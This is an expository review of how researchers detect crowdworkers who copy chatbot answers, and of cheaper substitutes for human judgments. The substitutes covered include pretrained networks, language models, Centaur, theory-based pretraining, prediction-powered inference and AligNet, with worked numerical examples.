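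Suppose the model calls a set of comments toxic, and people agree with it on 60% of them. Two honest workers might give the same answer to the same comment 70% of the time. On two different comments, they would match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so their score is 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. A worker who copies the model says "toxic" every time and matches an honest worker 60% of the time, whether the comments are the same or different, so the score is zero. Two copiers always match, on the same comment or different ones, so they also score zero.

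This example assumes that a copier's chatbot gives exactly the same answers as the researcher's model. The paper's strongest guarantee requires something close to this. Once the researcher's model has answered, a cheater's chatbot must add almost no information about the true answer or other cheaters' answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models and found that it generally fails, even when both sets of answers come from the same model. When the models matched, a weaker condition generally held, in which two people's answers still had more in common than a person's and a chatbot's did, or two chatbots' did. This weaker condition is enough to catch workers who copy or click at random on some or all questions, but not those who blend their own judgment with the chatbot's.

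To test the method, they took existing labels of toxic comments and of preferences between chatbot responses, and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or usually gave the most common answer. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen real worker outscores a randomly chosen cheater. On the preference data, this was 0.85 with the new method and 0.70 with peer prediction without the extra model. In the worst tenth of the simulations, it was at most 0.77 with the new method and at most 0.43, worse than chance, with the older one. On the toxicity labels, the improvement was only 0.01 to 0.02.

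A success rate of 0.85 is too low to justify punishing individual workers. If 100 of 1,000 workers are cheaters, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches half of the cheaters would also flag about 64 honest workers. If only ten are cheaters, the same cut-off would catch five of them and flag about 71 honest workers. The scores are more useful for comparing whole datasets or deciding whose work to check first.

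The method also assumes that workers are alike. Someone with firm but unusual tastes will rarely match the others and can score as badly as a cheater. The method also needs several people to answer each question, which rules out most of the THINGS triplets. As chatbots come closer to typical human answers, honest workers will have less in common beyond what the model's answer already explains.

### When a copied answer matters

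A correct transcription of a receipt is useful whether a person or a model produced it. Half of the 120 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about acceptable use named some situation in which limited help from a model would be fine, such as factual tasks or polishing grammar. But copying can still make errors coincide. If three people are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority answer is right 97% of the time. If all three copy a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the majority is right only 95% of the time, and comparing their identical answers can't reveal the mistakes.

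An answer copied from a chatbot, however sensible, has no value when the aim is to learn what people think. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and a fifth of participants copy a chatbot that always picks A. The recorded share would be 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%. A larger sample doesn't correct this error, just as it doesn't correct the error from people who choose at random. A reward model fitted to these answers would learn the chatbot's preferences as if they were human. Researchers who openly use models in place of participants can at least compare the models' answers with people's.

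Zhang, Walatka and colleagues saw this kind of distortion when they asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who failed an AI test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

Soft labels and noise ceilings are especially vulnerable to chatbot-written answers, because both depend on the spread of answers, and chatbots' answers vary less than people's. Chatbots can also affect the behaviour of participants who don't use them. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, point out that participants who suspect their partner in an experiment is a machine may trust it less or cooperate less.

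### The price of proof

The surest way to know that answers are human is to watch people give them. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions, but note that these need far more staff. Supervising the THINGS trials one person at a time would have taken about 5,100 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, for a task that cost $27,600 in pay.

Researchers can save money by checking people once and inviting the reliable ones back. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) proposes recruiting broadly for a first study, then admitting to the main study only those who gave high-quality answers. This suits cases where a few workers produce most of the bad data. But it also makes the sample more selective, and if researchers mistake unusual answers for careless ones, they will exclude the people whose disagreement they may most need to record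 for alignment.

Identity checks have a similar drawback. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, expect researchers to turn to video monitoring, eye tracking and biometric checks as agents become cheaper. They warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and people outside rich Western countries are the most likely to refuse these checks, and these are the groups that online recruitment was most useful for reaching.

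## Tests of cheaper substitutes for human judgments

Checking that participants are human makes every judgment more expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper substitutes for human judgments. These include pretrained networks, text descriptions, theories of how people choose, and language models that answer an experiment's questions.

### Pretrained networks and text descriptions

Marjieh and colleagues ran the broadest early test in 2022, using 611 pretrained networks (569 for images, 36 for audio and 6 for video). They predicted how similar people would find two items from the cosine similarity between the items' embeddings, then compared these predictions with human ratings of 31,320 pairs. The items were photographs of animals, furniture and vegetables; recordings of actors speaking with different emotions; and short videos of activities. They released 206,339 human judgments in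 all, including people's descriptions of the items.

The best family of image networks, Swin, had an average correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for only 44% of the variation in the ratings. The best correlations were 0.51 for audio and 0.65 for video. Image networks with more parameters tended to match the ratings better (r = 0.39). Networks that were more accurate at naming objects also tended to match them better, but the relationship was weaker (r = 0.26).

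The researchers also collected two kinds of description, full-sentence captions and short tags. To collect tags, they showed each item to at least about ten participants, one after another. Each person rated the tags from earlier participants from one to five stars, flagged irrelevant ones and added any that were missing. A word-embedding model then computed how similar two items' tags were.

On the videos, these tags reached a correlation of 0.74, higher than any video network's. Tags from the first participant in each chain reached 0.44, a single highly rated tag per video reached 0.35, and the dataset's own activity labels reached 0.64. Several tags probably work better because videos can be alike in several ways. For example, playing accordion and beatboxing are both musical, but the label "playing accordion" leaves that out.

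For the photographs, the researchers also tested captions from an image-captioning model in place of human descriptions. These gave a correlation of only 0.29. Captioning models have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is a poor guide to how well machine captions would work now.

People spent a median total of 187 to 291 seconds describing each recording or video. At $12 an hour, describing 50,000 items would cost between $31,000 and $49,000, close to the earlier estimate of $50,000. Rating pairs is cheaper for small collections. If each pair needs five ratings of 5 seconds each, descriptions save time only above roughly 25 items.

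### Why combining them worked best

None of the methods matched the inter-rater reliability of the human ratings. The closest was stacking, Marjieh and colleagues' term for joining the embedding of an item's captions to the embeddings that networks computed from the item itself. Methods that used descriptions alone came second on average, and methods that used networks alone came third.

Joining two embeddings amounts to averaging their similarities. If the network's embedding has length 1 and the text embedding has length w, the cosine similarity of two joined embeddings is

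(s_network + w² s_text) / (1 + w²),

where s_network and s_text are the separate similarities. The researchers chose w using human ratings of the pairs among just 20 items.

Averaging helps when the two sources make different errors. Suppose each correlates 0.65 with human ratings. Their average correlates 0.75 with the ratings if the sources correlate 0.5 with each other, but only 0.67 if they correlate 0.9. The improvement from stacking was modest, so the descriptions and the networks seem to have captured much, but not all, of the same information. A caption of an animal photograph may leave out the pose or the exact shade of fur, and a network may not capture that two different-looking animals are both pets.

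Stacking separately trained models also worked better than stacking the image and text embeddings of CLIP, a model trained on images and text together. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that joint training discards some information from each source. Re-weighting the embeddings' dimensions using a small set of human judgments often improved predictions from captions but could make the networks' predictions worse.

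### Language models as judges of similarity

A language model can also answer the similarity question directly. When Marjieh and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 on the photographs, the correlation was 0.62, slightly below the best image networks. Later studies used newer models and the much larger THINGS collection.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to ChatGPT-3.5, which accepts only text, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. They collected millions of model judgments of the THINGS objects and fitted a 66-dimensional map to each model's answers, as Hebart and colleagues had done for people. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as one for animals and one for fine-grained patterns. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*,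 Ramidi and Scharp (2026) report that the models' maps aligned strongly with the human map and with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces and places.

A model can have a map similar to people's and still answer particular questions differently. If it separates animals from tools, it will agree with people on a large share of random pairs, even if it orders the animals differently. Predicting single choices is harder. *Human alignment of neural network representations* put the noise ceiling for the THINGS triplets at about 67%. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) put it at 67.7% and found that representations from Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, scored below it.

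Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models on 128 of the THINGS objects. They asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to x: y or z?" and fitted a 30-dimensional map to its answers. Using the formula d N log₂ N from sampling theory, with d = 30 dimensions and N = 128 objects, they had calculated that they needed at least 26,900 or so answers per model. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and measured how much of the variation in the human map the aligned map explained.

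Models fine-tuned to follow instructions matched the human map significantly better than those without this training. Model size (100 million to 42 billion parameters) and training on images as well as text both had little influence. Some of the advantage of fine-tuning may come from understanding the task. The prompt asked for only the item's name, and a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may answer poorly even if its internal representations are good.

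People and models were also given different tasks. People saw photographs and picked the odd one out, while the models read words and picked the item closer to a reference. Studdiford and colleagues report that the two formats produce comparable maps, but the models couldn't respond to an object's colour in a photograph they hadn't seen.

Text substitutes for some kinds of judgment better than for others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people well except on features that depend on the senses or movement. This fits the earlier success of stacking, which adds information from the image or sound to a verbal description.

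A language model that gives the typical human answer may still fail to reproduce the spread of answers. *SimBench* tests how well models predict the way a group's answers divide between the options. The best model of 2025 scored about 41, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split between all the options scores 0. Instruction tuning improved predictions where most people agreed but made them worse where opinion was divided. This is compatible with Studdiford and colleagues' result, because a map of average similarity records what people tend to agree on. Developers may therefore want different models for producing soft labels and for producing similarity maps.

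### Pretraining on a theory's choices

Researchers can use a psychological theory to generate as many artificial choices between gambles as they like. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues did this with BEAST, the leading theory in a 2015 competition to predict human choices.

BEAST computes a total for each gamble by adding an estimate of its expected value to a second quantity, which comes from imagining a few outcomes. These outcomes are sampled in ways that reflect four tendencies: assuming the worst, treating all outcomes as equally likely, attending mainly to whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and avoiding immediate regret. The theory predicts that a person will choose gamble A over gamble B if A's total, with some random error, is higher than B's.

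Bourgin and colleagues used a program to generate about 100,000 new problems and used BEAST to predict the share of people who would choose A in each. They trained a small neural network to reproduce these predictions, then fine-tuned it on real human choices in small steps so that it would keep most of what it had learned from BEAST.

The 2015 competition reserved 30 of its 90 problems for testing, and the table shows the error on those 30. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error, which gives the typical size of an error in percentage points.

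| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on human choices alone | 0.0739 | 27 points |
| BEAST alone | 0.0099 | 10 points |
| Competition winner, a modified BEAST | 0.0088 | 9 points |
| Machine learning with BEAST's components and prediction as inputs | 0.0070 | 8 points |
| Network pretrained on BEAST, then fine-tuned | 0.0053 | 7 points |

Sixty training problems were far too few for a network to learn how people choose, but they were enough to correct a theory that was already fairly accurate. The method also had the lowest error, 0.0048, on an expanded set of problems from a 2018 competition. The paper describes this as a 16% improvement on BEAST, but the improvement calculated from its own figures is 31%. The 16% is the improvement on the competition's winning entry, which the same researchers had submitted.

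They collected choices13k partly to find out how much human data it takes for the advantage of pretraining to disappear. With 1% of the training data, or about 100 problems, the error was 0.016 with pretraining and 0.039 without it. With about 400 problems, the pretrained network already did slightly better than a random forest, a standard machine learning method, trained on all 10,400. With a quarter of the data, pretraining lowered the error by only 0.0009, and with all the data, the error was 0.00945 with pretraining and 0.00947 without it. Pretraining on the theory reduced the number of human judgments needed by thousands when data were scarce, but with the full dataset the network could learn almost everything useful in the theory directly from people. Some of the remaining error is presumably sampling noise, since few people answered each problem.

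But the theory itself drew on human data, because psychologists had built BEAST to explain decades of experiments on gambles. The choices13k problems also came from the same 100,000 problems used for pretraining, so the researchers had already trained the network on BEAST's predictions for every test problem. They hadn't trained it on the human choices for those problems, but the test doesn't show how well the method works on kinds of problems that BEAST wasn't meant to cover.

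### Generative similarity

A theory can also supply similarity judgments. In *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity*, Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues (2024) begin with a model of how items are produced. They define the generative similarity of two items as the probability of seeing both if they came from the same source, divided by the probability of seeing both if they came from two independently chosen sources.

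Suppose each type of quadrilateral has right angles with an unknown probability θ, and all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Two shapes both have right angles with probability 1/3 (the average of θ²) if they are the same type, and 1/4 if their types are chosen independently. When both have right angles, their similarity is the ratio of these probabilities, 1/3 ÷ 1/4 = 4/3. When only the first shape has right angles, the similarity is 1/6 ÷ 1/4 = 2/3. With four independent features, such as right angles, equal sides, equal angles and parallel sides, the ratios multiply, so two shapes have a similarity of about 3.2 if they match on all four and about 1.6 if they match on three.

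The researchers used a stricter version in which each type of shape either always or never has a feature, so the similarity between two types depends on how many features differ. They fine-tuned a vision network to make the distances between its embeddings follow this measure, without any human similarity ratings. They then tested the network on a task where people look for the one quadrilateral among six that breaks the pattern. People make more errors on this task when the shapes are irregular, whereas baboons' errors don't depend on regularity.

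The network's errors also rose as the shapes became less regular (rank correlation 0.88). A network trained to name the type of shape showed no significant correlation (0.47). Another, trained to give similar embeddings to rotated and cropped versions of the same image, solved the task better than people did, but its errors didn't follow the human pattern either.

Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues also applied the method to geometric constructions made of lines and circles, training a network on 30 concepts and testing it on seven others. The network did better than two networks trained in other ways but worse than people. For photographs, they calculated similarity from the position of each object's name in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The resulting network predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the same two alternatives did.

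The main limitation, as the researchers say, is that someone has to specify the generative model. This was feasible for quadrilaterals because psychologists already had a good idea of which features matter to people. Nobody has a comparable model of what makes two jokes similar or one apology better than another.

### Centaur as a simulated participant

Centaur is a single model intended to substitute for participants in many different experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using the more than 10 million choices in Psych-101. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained additional ones, about 0.15% as many. The training text contained each experiment's instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. Only the choices counted towards the training error, so the model learned to predict people's responses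 rather than the rest of the text.

They first tested Centaur on participants they had left out of training, about a tenth of those in each experiment. Each model's score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for each task. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

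Predicting the behavior of new participants in a familiar experiment is a fairly easy test, so Binz, Akata and colleagues also gave Centaur three harder ones. They replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, offered three options when similar tasks in the training data had two, and tested the model on logical reasoning, which was missing from its training data. Centaur predicted people's behavior better than the original Llama in all three.

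#### Predicting and generating

Critics have since questioned how to interpret these scores. In most of the tests, Centaur predicted a participant's next choice using everything that person had done so far. A simulated participant has to continue from its own earlier choices, with no real person's choices to correct it.

Suppose people choose repeatedly between two slot machines, A and B, and A pays out more often. They gradually learn this, and also tend to repeat their last choice. A model that always predicts a 90% chance of repetition could be quite accurate when it is given each person's previous choice. If it has to generate the whole sequence of choices, starting from a random one, it will choose A only half the time on average, because it ignores the payouts.

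In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues agreed that Centaur predicts choices well, but found that the behaviour it generated differed systematically from human data. They concluded that Centaur isn't yet reliable enough to replace participants when researchers try out new experiments.

Binz, Akata and colleagues had already run simulations of this kind in their original paper. In one gambling task, Centaur earned about as much as people did, and in a task that requires planning, its simulated participants used a similar range of strategies to people. These results show that Centaur can generate human-like behaviour in some tasks, but researchers still can't tell in advance whether it will do so in a new one.

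#### Shortcuts and instructions

Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu tested whether Centaur might be relying on patterns in people's sequences of choices. When they removed the information about the task, Centaur kept much of its predictive accuracy. Habits such as repeating or alternating choices are a real part of human behaviour, so a model can legitimately use them. But they are little help in predicting someone's first answer to a new question, which is what most users of a substitute want to know. The specialised cognitive models may also have predicted less accurately than Centaur partly because they left such habits out.

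Wei Liu and Nai Ding ran a similar test on four tasks. In separate versions, they removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always give the same letter. Even with only the choices left, Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. When told to always give the same letter, it still predicted the participants' original choices well, although a person following that order would have behaved quite differently. Centaur predicted best with the original text, so the instructions had some effect.

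The single-letter test is hard to interpret because the prompt still contained the choices of a participant who had not been giving the same letter every time. Even a model that understood the instruction could reasonably predict that this person would keep ignoring it. A better test would give Centaur the new instructions with no earlier choices and let it generate its own.

#### A model without a theory

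Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur doesn't explain human cognition and that its successes don't depend on thinking as people do. They tested it on tasks where human limits are well known. It could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and it could be prompted to produce reaction times of one millisecond. A language model can access every digit in its prompt, so its design doesn't limit its memory in the way human memory is limited.

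Binz, Akata and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to turn Centaur into a theory. They propose using it to find what existing theories miss, and give an example in which people chose between products based on expert ratings. They used a language model to generate a simple strategy that people might be using. They then used choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy did not to revise the strategy. The revised version predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, can be written in a few lines.

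Centaur's lack of a theory matters when a developer wants to use it on a task for which there are no human data, even if the developer cares only about good predictions. A developer can at least consider whether BEAST's four tendencies are likely to apply to the new task, but the main evidence for Centaur is its record on other tasks, which the digit test shows can be misleading.

### Correcting model answers with a small human sample

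A biased substitute can still be useful if people also answer some of the same questions. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues described a general method for this called prediction-powered inference. A model answers every question, people answer a random sample, and the researcher uses the sample to estimate and remove the model's average error. David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon adapted the method to social science as the mixed-subjects design, which combines human participants with simulated ones.

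Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new chatbot's responses to the old one's. There are 10,500 pairs of responses. A language model judges all of them, and people judge a random 500, with one person per pair. The results for these 500 are as follows.

| | Model prefers new | Model prefers old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person prefers new | 280 | 25 | 305 |
| Person prefers old | 80 | 115 | 195 |
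| Total | 360 | 140 | 500 |

People preferred the new chatbot in 61% of the 500 pairs, but the model picked it in 72%, overstating the preference by 11 points. The model picked the new chatbot in 70% of the other 10,000 pairs, so the simplest correction gives an estimate of 70 − 11 = 59% for people's preference on those pairs.

Subtracting the full error isn't always the best choice, because a model that agrees poorly with people adds noise. The improved version gives the model's answers a weight λ:

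estimate = human share + λ × (model's share on the other pairs − model's share on the judged pairs).

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves the model out. The best value depends on how closely the two sets of answers correlate. Here it is about 0.57, which gives an estimate of 61 + 0.57 × (70 − 72), or 59.9%.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70% | 0.5 points, ignoring its bias |
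| 500 human judgments alone | 61% | 2.2 points |
| Simple correction | 59% | 2.0 points |
| Weighted correction | 59.9% | 1.8 points |

The estimate from the model alone appears to be the most precise, but it is about ten points off. The weighted correction is as precise as about 700 human judgments would be, so 10,500 model answers replaced roughly 200 human ones. At 57 seconds per judgment and $12 an hour, that saves about $39. The gain is small because the correlation between the model's answers and people's is only 0.55. They agreed on 79% of pairs, but they would often agree by chance because both usually prefer the new chatbot. If the correlation were 0.9, the corrected estimate would be as precise as about 2,200 human judgments.

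The correction doesn't assume that the model resembles people, so it is much safer than using the model's answers directly. But the 500 pairs must be a random sample of the ones the developer cares about, and the people who judge them must represent the right population. If some of these people secretly copy a similar chatbot, the model's error will look smaller than it is. The method also corrects only the average. It doesn't show which of the model's other 10,000 answers are wrong, so a developer who trains a reward model on those individual answers still trains it on the errors.

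### Validation without human data

Researchers most need a substitute for human judgments where they have none to check it against. The comparisons described here used common animals, household objects and gambles because the human answers already existed. For the 128 objects in Studdiford and colleagues' study, people could have answered the same 35,000 questions for about $580, at 5 seconds each and $12 an hour. A substitute would be much more useful for medical images or for speakers of languages with little written text. Marjieh and colleagues point out that suitable pretrained networks may not exist for such material, and that some languages have no language model either. For those languages, they suggest counting the words that two descriptions have in common. On the English video tags, this method reached a correlation of 0.56 with human judgments.

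Good results on one kind of item may not carry over to another. The average correlation of 0.58 for one older image network, VGG16, had a standard deviation of 0.11 across the three sets of photographs and different versions of the network. Researchers can estimate the risk by leaving out whole categories, for example by tuning a method on animals and furniture and then testing it on vegetables. If accuracy falls sharply, the method is unlikely to work on X-rays. Good accuracy on vegetables wouldn't show that the method works on X-rays, because X-rays may differ from animals and furniture in ways that vegetables do not.

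Agreement between several substitutes is weak evidence too. Ramidi and Scharp review many cases where independently trained systems represent the world similarly, but warn that the shared structure may come from the human conditions under which all the training data were produced. Two language models trained on much the same text can agree and both be wrong about people who seldom write online.

The problem is less severe when researchers can collect at least a few human judgments. The precision of a random sample depends on the number of judgments and hardly at all on how many questions the model has answered, so 500 judgments can check the average of a million model answers as well as the average of 10,000. Each new model needs its own test, but researchers can reuse the same judgments, as they have done with the THINGS triplets to test image networks, ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

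A small random sample is least informative about rare types of prompts. If 1% of prompts concern self-harm, a random sample of 500 judgments will include only about five on such prompts. Even if the model agrees with people on all five, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A developer who needs to be right about these prompts has to sample them deliberately and pay people to judge them.

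## What models gain from training on human judgments

If a lack of human judgments holds models back, adding some to their training should make them measurably better. Several groups have tried this with vision models, measuring both agreement with people's judgments and performance on ordinary tasks, such as recognising objects. So far, the added judgments have made much more difference to agreement than to performance on ordinary tasks.

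### How AligNet works

The largest of these experiments is AligNet, described by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in November 2025. It starts from a common weakness of vision models, which are better at grouping similar dog breeds than at capturing broad relationships. In one classifier's embedding, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. In an example from Lampinen and Greff's *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025), most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat.

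Muttenthaler and colleagues first made a "teacher" from SigLIP-So400m, a network trained on images paired with text. It represents each image as a list of 1,152 numbers, x. They left the network unchanged and learned a transformation, x′ = Wx + b, that makes the similarities between images fit the 4.7 million THINGS triplets. As in the model by Born and colleagues, the similarities within a triplet determine the probability of each choice.

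A single choice doesn't show how close the decision was, so the researchers fitted a map to the human answers in which each object has a range of possible positions. They used this map to estimate how likely people were to choose each pair, then trained the teacher to match these probabilities. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling, so that images that were already neighbours mostly stayed neighbours. The teacher's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

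The researchers then used the teacher to generate synthetic judgments. They clustered the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs by the teacher's embedding and made 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. They recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet.

Finally, they fine-tuned other vision networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities. They adjusted all of each student's parameters but penalized large changes from the original values.

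The 4.7 million human judgments yielded only about twice as many synthetic ones, but the number of photographs grew nearly 700 times, from 1,854 to 1.28 million.

### Agreement with people on Levels

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments called Levels. They recruited 508 people and kept data from 473, each of whom judged 330 triplets. Five people saw each triplet. Coarse triplets show three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

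The researchers also trained students on judgments from the same teacher without the THINGS transformation. This control separates the effect of the human judgments from that of copying a strong network. The table shows how often three of the networks matched the majority of the five people.

| Network | Triplets | Original | Teacher without human judgments | Teacher with human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
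| ViT-B | Coarse | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-B | Fine | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| DINOv2 | Coarse | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| DINOv2 | Fine | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |
| SigLIP | Coarse | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| SigLIP | Fine | 53.4% | 57.4% | 60.9% |

ViT-B gained nearly 32 points on coarse triplets, but 20 of those points came from copying the teacher without any human judgments. DINOv2 got worse when it copied that teacher. Across the three networks, the human judgments added 12 to 19 points on coarse triplets and 3 to 7 on fine ones. The smaller gain on fine triplets makes sense because three random THINGS objects rarely belong to the same category.

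On coarse triplets, the student models scored above the human reliability of 61.9%, but the two figures measure different things, so this doesn't mean that the models understand human similarity better than people do. Reliability is how often one person matches the majority of the other four, while a model's score is how often it matches the majority of all five. Suppose 60% of people would drop the first image in a triplet and 40% the second. One person matches the majority of four others about 53% of the time (breaking ties at random), but a model that always drops the first image matches the majority of five 68% of the time.

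The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. The researchers used response time as a sign of human uncertainty and compared it with how evenly each model spread its probabilities. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the two rose from between about 0 and 0.18 in the original networks to roughly 0.4 to 0.5 after training.

### Recognising objects

In one-shot classification, a model gets a single labelled example of each class and then classifies new images. AligNet training improved performance on this task in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on a set of pet photographs rose 2.7-fold.

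Most of this improvement didn't depend on human judgments, since students of the teacher trained without them improved almost as much. Students of the human-aligned teacher had higher one-shot accuracy in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage.

AligNet training also made the networks more robust. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points. The average gains were 1.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 on sketches, sculptures and other renditions, though SigLIP networks got slightly worse on both. These gains are modest compared with the effect of the original training data. A standard classifier trained with AligNet correctly classified only 15.2% of ImageNet-A, while CLIP reached 50% without AligNet.

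In another test, the researchers trained a classifier on some members of a category, such as Dalmatians, and tested it on others, such as poodles. All the students improved, and so did the teacher when the researchers fine-tuned it on its own synthetic judgments. Some students overtook the teacher on one of the four datasets. The researchers see this as suggestive evidence that the human contribution matters more here, since the teacher could not have improved just by copying itself. But the way they sampled the triplets could also explain it, because grouping photographs into clusters adds structure of its own.

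### Would more human judgments have helped?

These experiments compare a teacher fitted to all 4.7 million THINGS triplets with one fitted to none, so they can't show how many human judgments the teacher needed. It may have needed far fewer, since the map fitted to the first 1.46 million judgments already predicted people's choices as well as the later map did.

Muttenthaler and colleagues varied the amount of synthetic data. Models trained with a hundredth of the triplets, or a hundredth of the photographs, kept most of the gain in one-shot accuracy. The researchers expect little further benefit from using more than 10 million triplets.

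They also tried training students directly on the THINGS answers. One-shot accuracy on ImageNet was lower than the original network's in almost every case, and these students agreed with the THINGS answers even less than students trained on AligNet did. Lampinen and Greff think powerful networks overfit and forget earlier skills because there are so few images. But the number of images can't be the whole explanation if about 13,000 photographs were enough for most of AligNet's benefit. The type of triplet seems to matter too, since synthetic triplets drawn at random, as in THINGS, worked much less well than triplets drawn from clusters. Another difference is that the human answers were single choices, while the teacher gave probabilities.

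If 100,000 well-chosen triplets are enough, people could judge them directly. If participants worked as fast as those in THINGS and earned $12 an hour, one answer per triplet would cost about $1,100, and five answers about $5,600. Levels already contains more than 150,000 human answers about ImageNet photographs, for which participants earned about £4,000 in total. Training on some of these answers and testing on the rest would show whether a teacher is needed. However, the estimate of 100,000 is based on one-shot accuracy, which depended little on the human judgments. Matching people more closely might take more triplets.

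### Errors that students can inherit

Generating more triplets only repeats the teacher's systematic errors. Some of these errors probably come from THINGS, which covers some subjects better than others. AligNet improved agreement with people's ratings of animals and cars but made no apparent difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest this is because THINGS contains more objects related to animals and cars.

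The teacher's clusters also determine which triplets the students learn from. Suppose the teacher puts toy cars in a cluster with real vehicles, while people would group them with other toys. Many triplets will then pair a toy car with a lorry, and the teacher will usually label the two as belonging together. No triplet contains three photographs from the same cluster, so the students get little training on fine distinctions.

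Students don't necessarily copy every mistake, because the penalty on large changes preserves some of what they had already learned. On fine triplets, every student scored higher than the teacher, although the smallest did so by less than a tenth of a point. The researchers also showed people cases where an AligNet student and a student of the control teacher disagreed. Every participant agreed more often with the AligNet student.

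Other limits come from the human data. The teacher model gives each pair of images a single similarity score, regardless of who is judging or in what context. Born and colleagues added context to networks aligned in this way, but this still doesn't account for differences between individual judges.

### Soft labels and fewer annotators

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) tested a simpler use of human judgments in an earlier paper, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected the CIFAR-10H labels by asking people to choose one of ten categories for each photograph. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, which the researchers saw as an advantage because people would disagree about them. Each photograph's soft label was the share of its about 51 answers that went to each category.

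Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on 9,000 of the photographs at a time, with either soft or ordinary labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on similar photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a much less similar set, in which zebras, for example, counted as horses. Soft labels also made the networks much less confident when they were wrong and, the researchers report, better at resisting adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly to make a network misclassify it.

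This was an inefficient use of about 460,000 judgments if the only goal was accuracy. Networks of this kind usually exceed 90% accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 standard training photographs with one label each. Soft labels are more useful for training a network to make less confident predictions when appropriate.

Another of their experiments suggests that a network may not need 51 answers per photograph. They took networks already trained on ordinary labels and fine-tuned them using several methods. One used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels to produce soft labels without people. Another gave every photograph in a category the same label, the average of people's answers for that category. The table shows cross-entropy, which is lower when a network gives more probability to the right answers. The first three rows compare predictions with people's answers, and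 the last three with the correct labels of new photographs.

| Test | Network | Ordinary labels | Mixup | Category average | Each photograph's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers | VGG | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| People's answers | DenseNet | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| People's answers | PyramidNet | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| New photographs | VGG | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
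| New photographs | DenseNet | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| New photographs | PyramidNet | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Answers about individual photographs were clearly best for predicting what people would say. On new photographs, category averages did about as well, and they require far fewer judgments. Collecting 200 answers for each of the ten categories takes 2,000 judgments, compared with 511,400 for CIFAR-10H, and keeps the standard error of any share to at most 3.5 percentage points.

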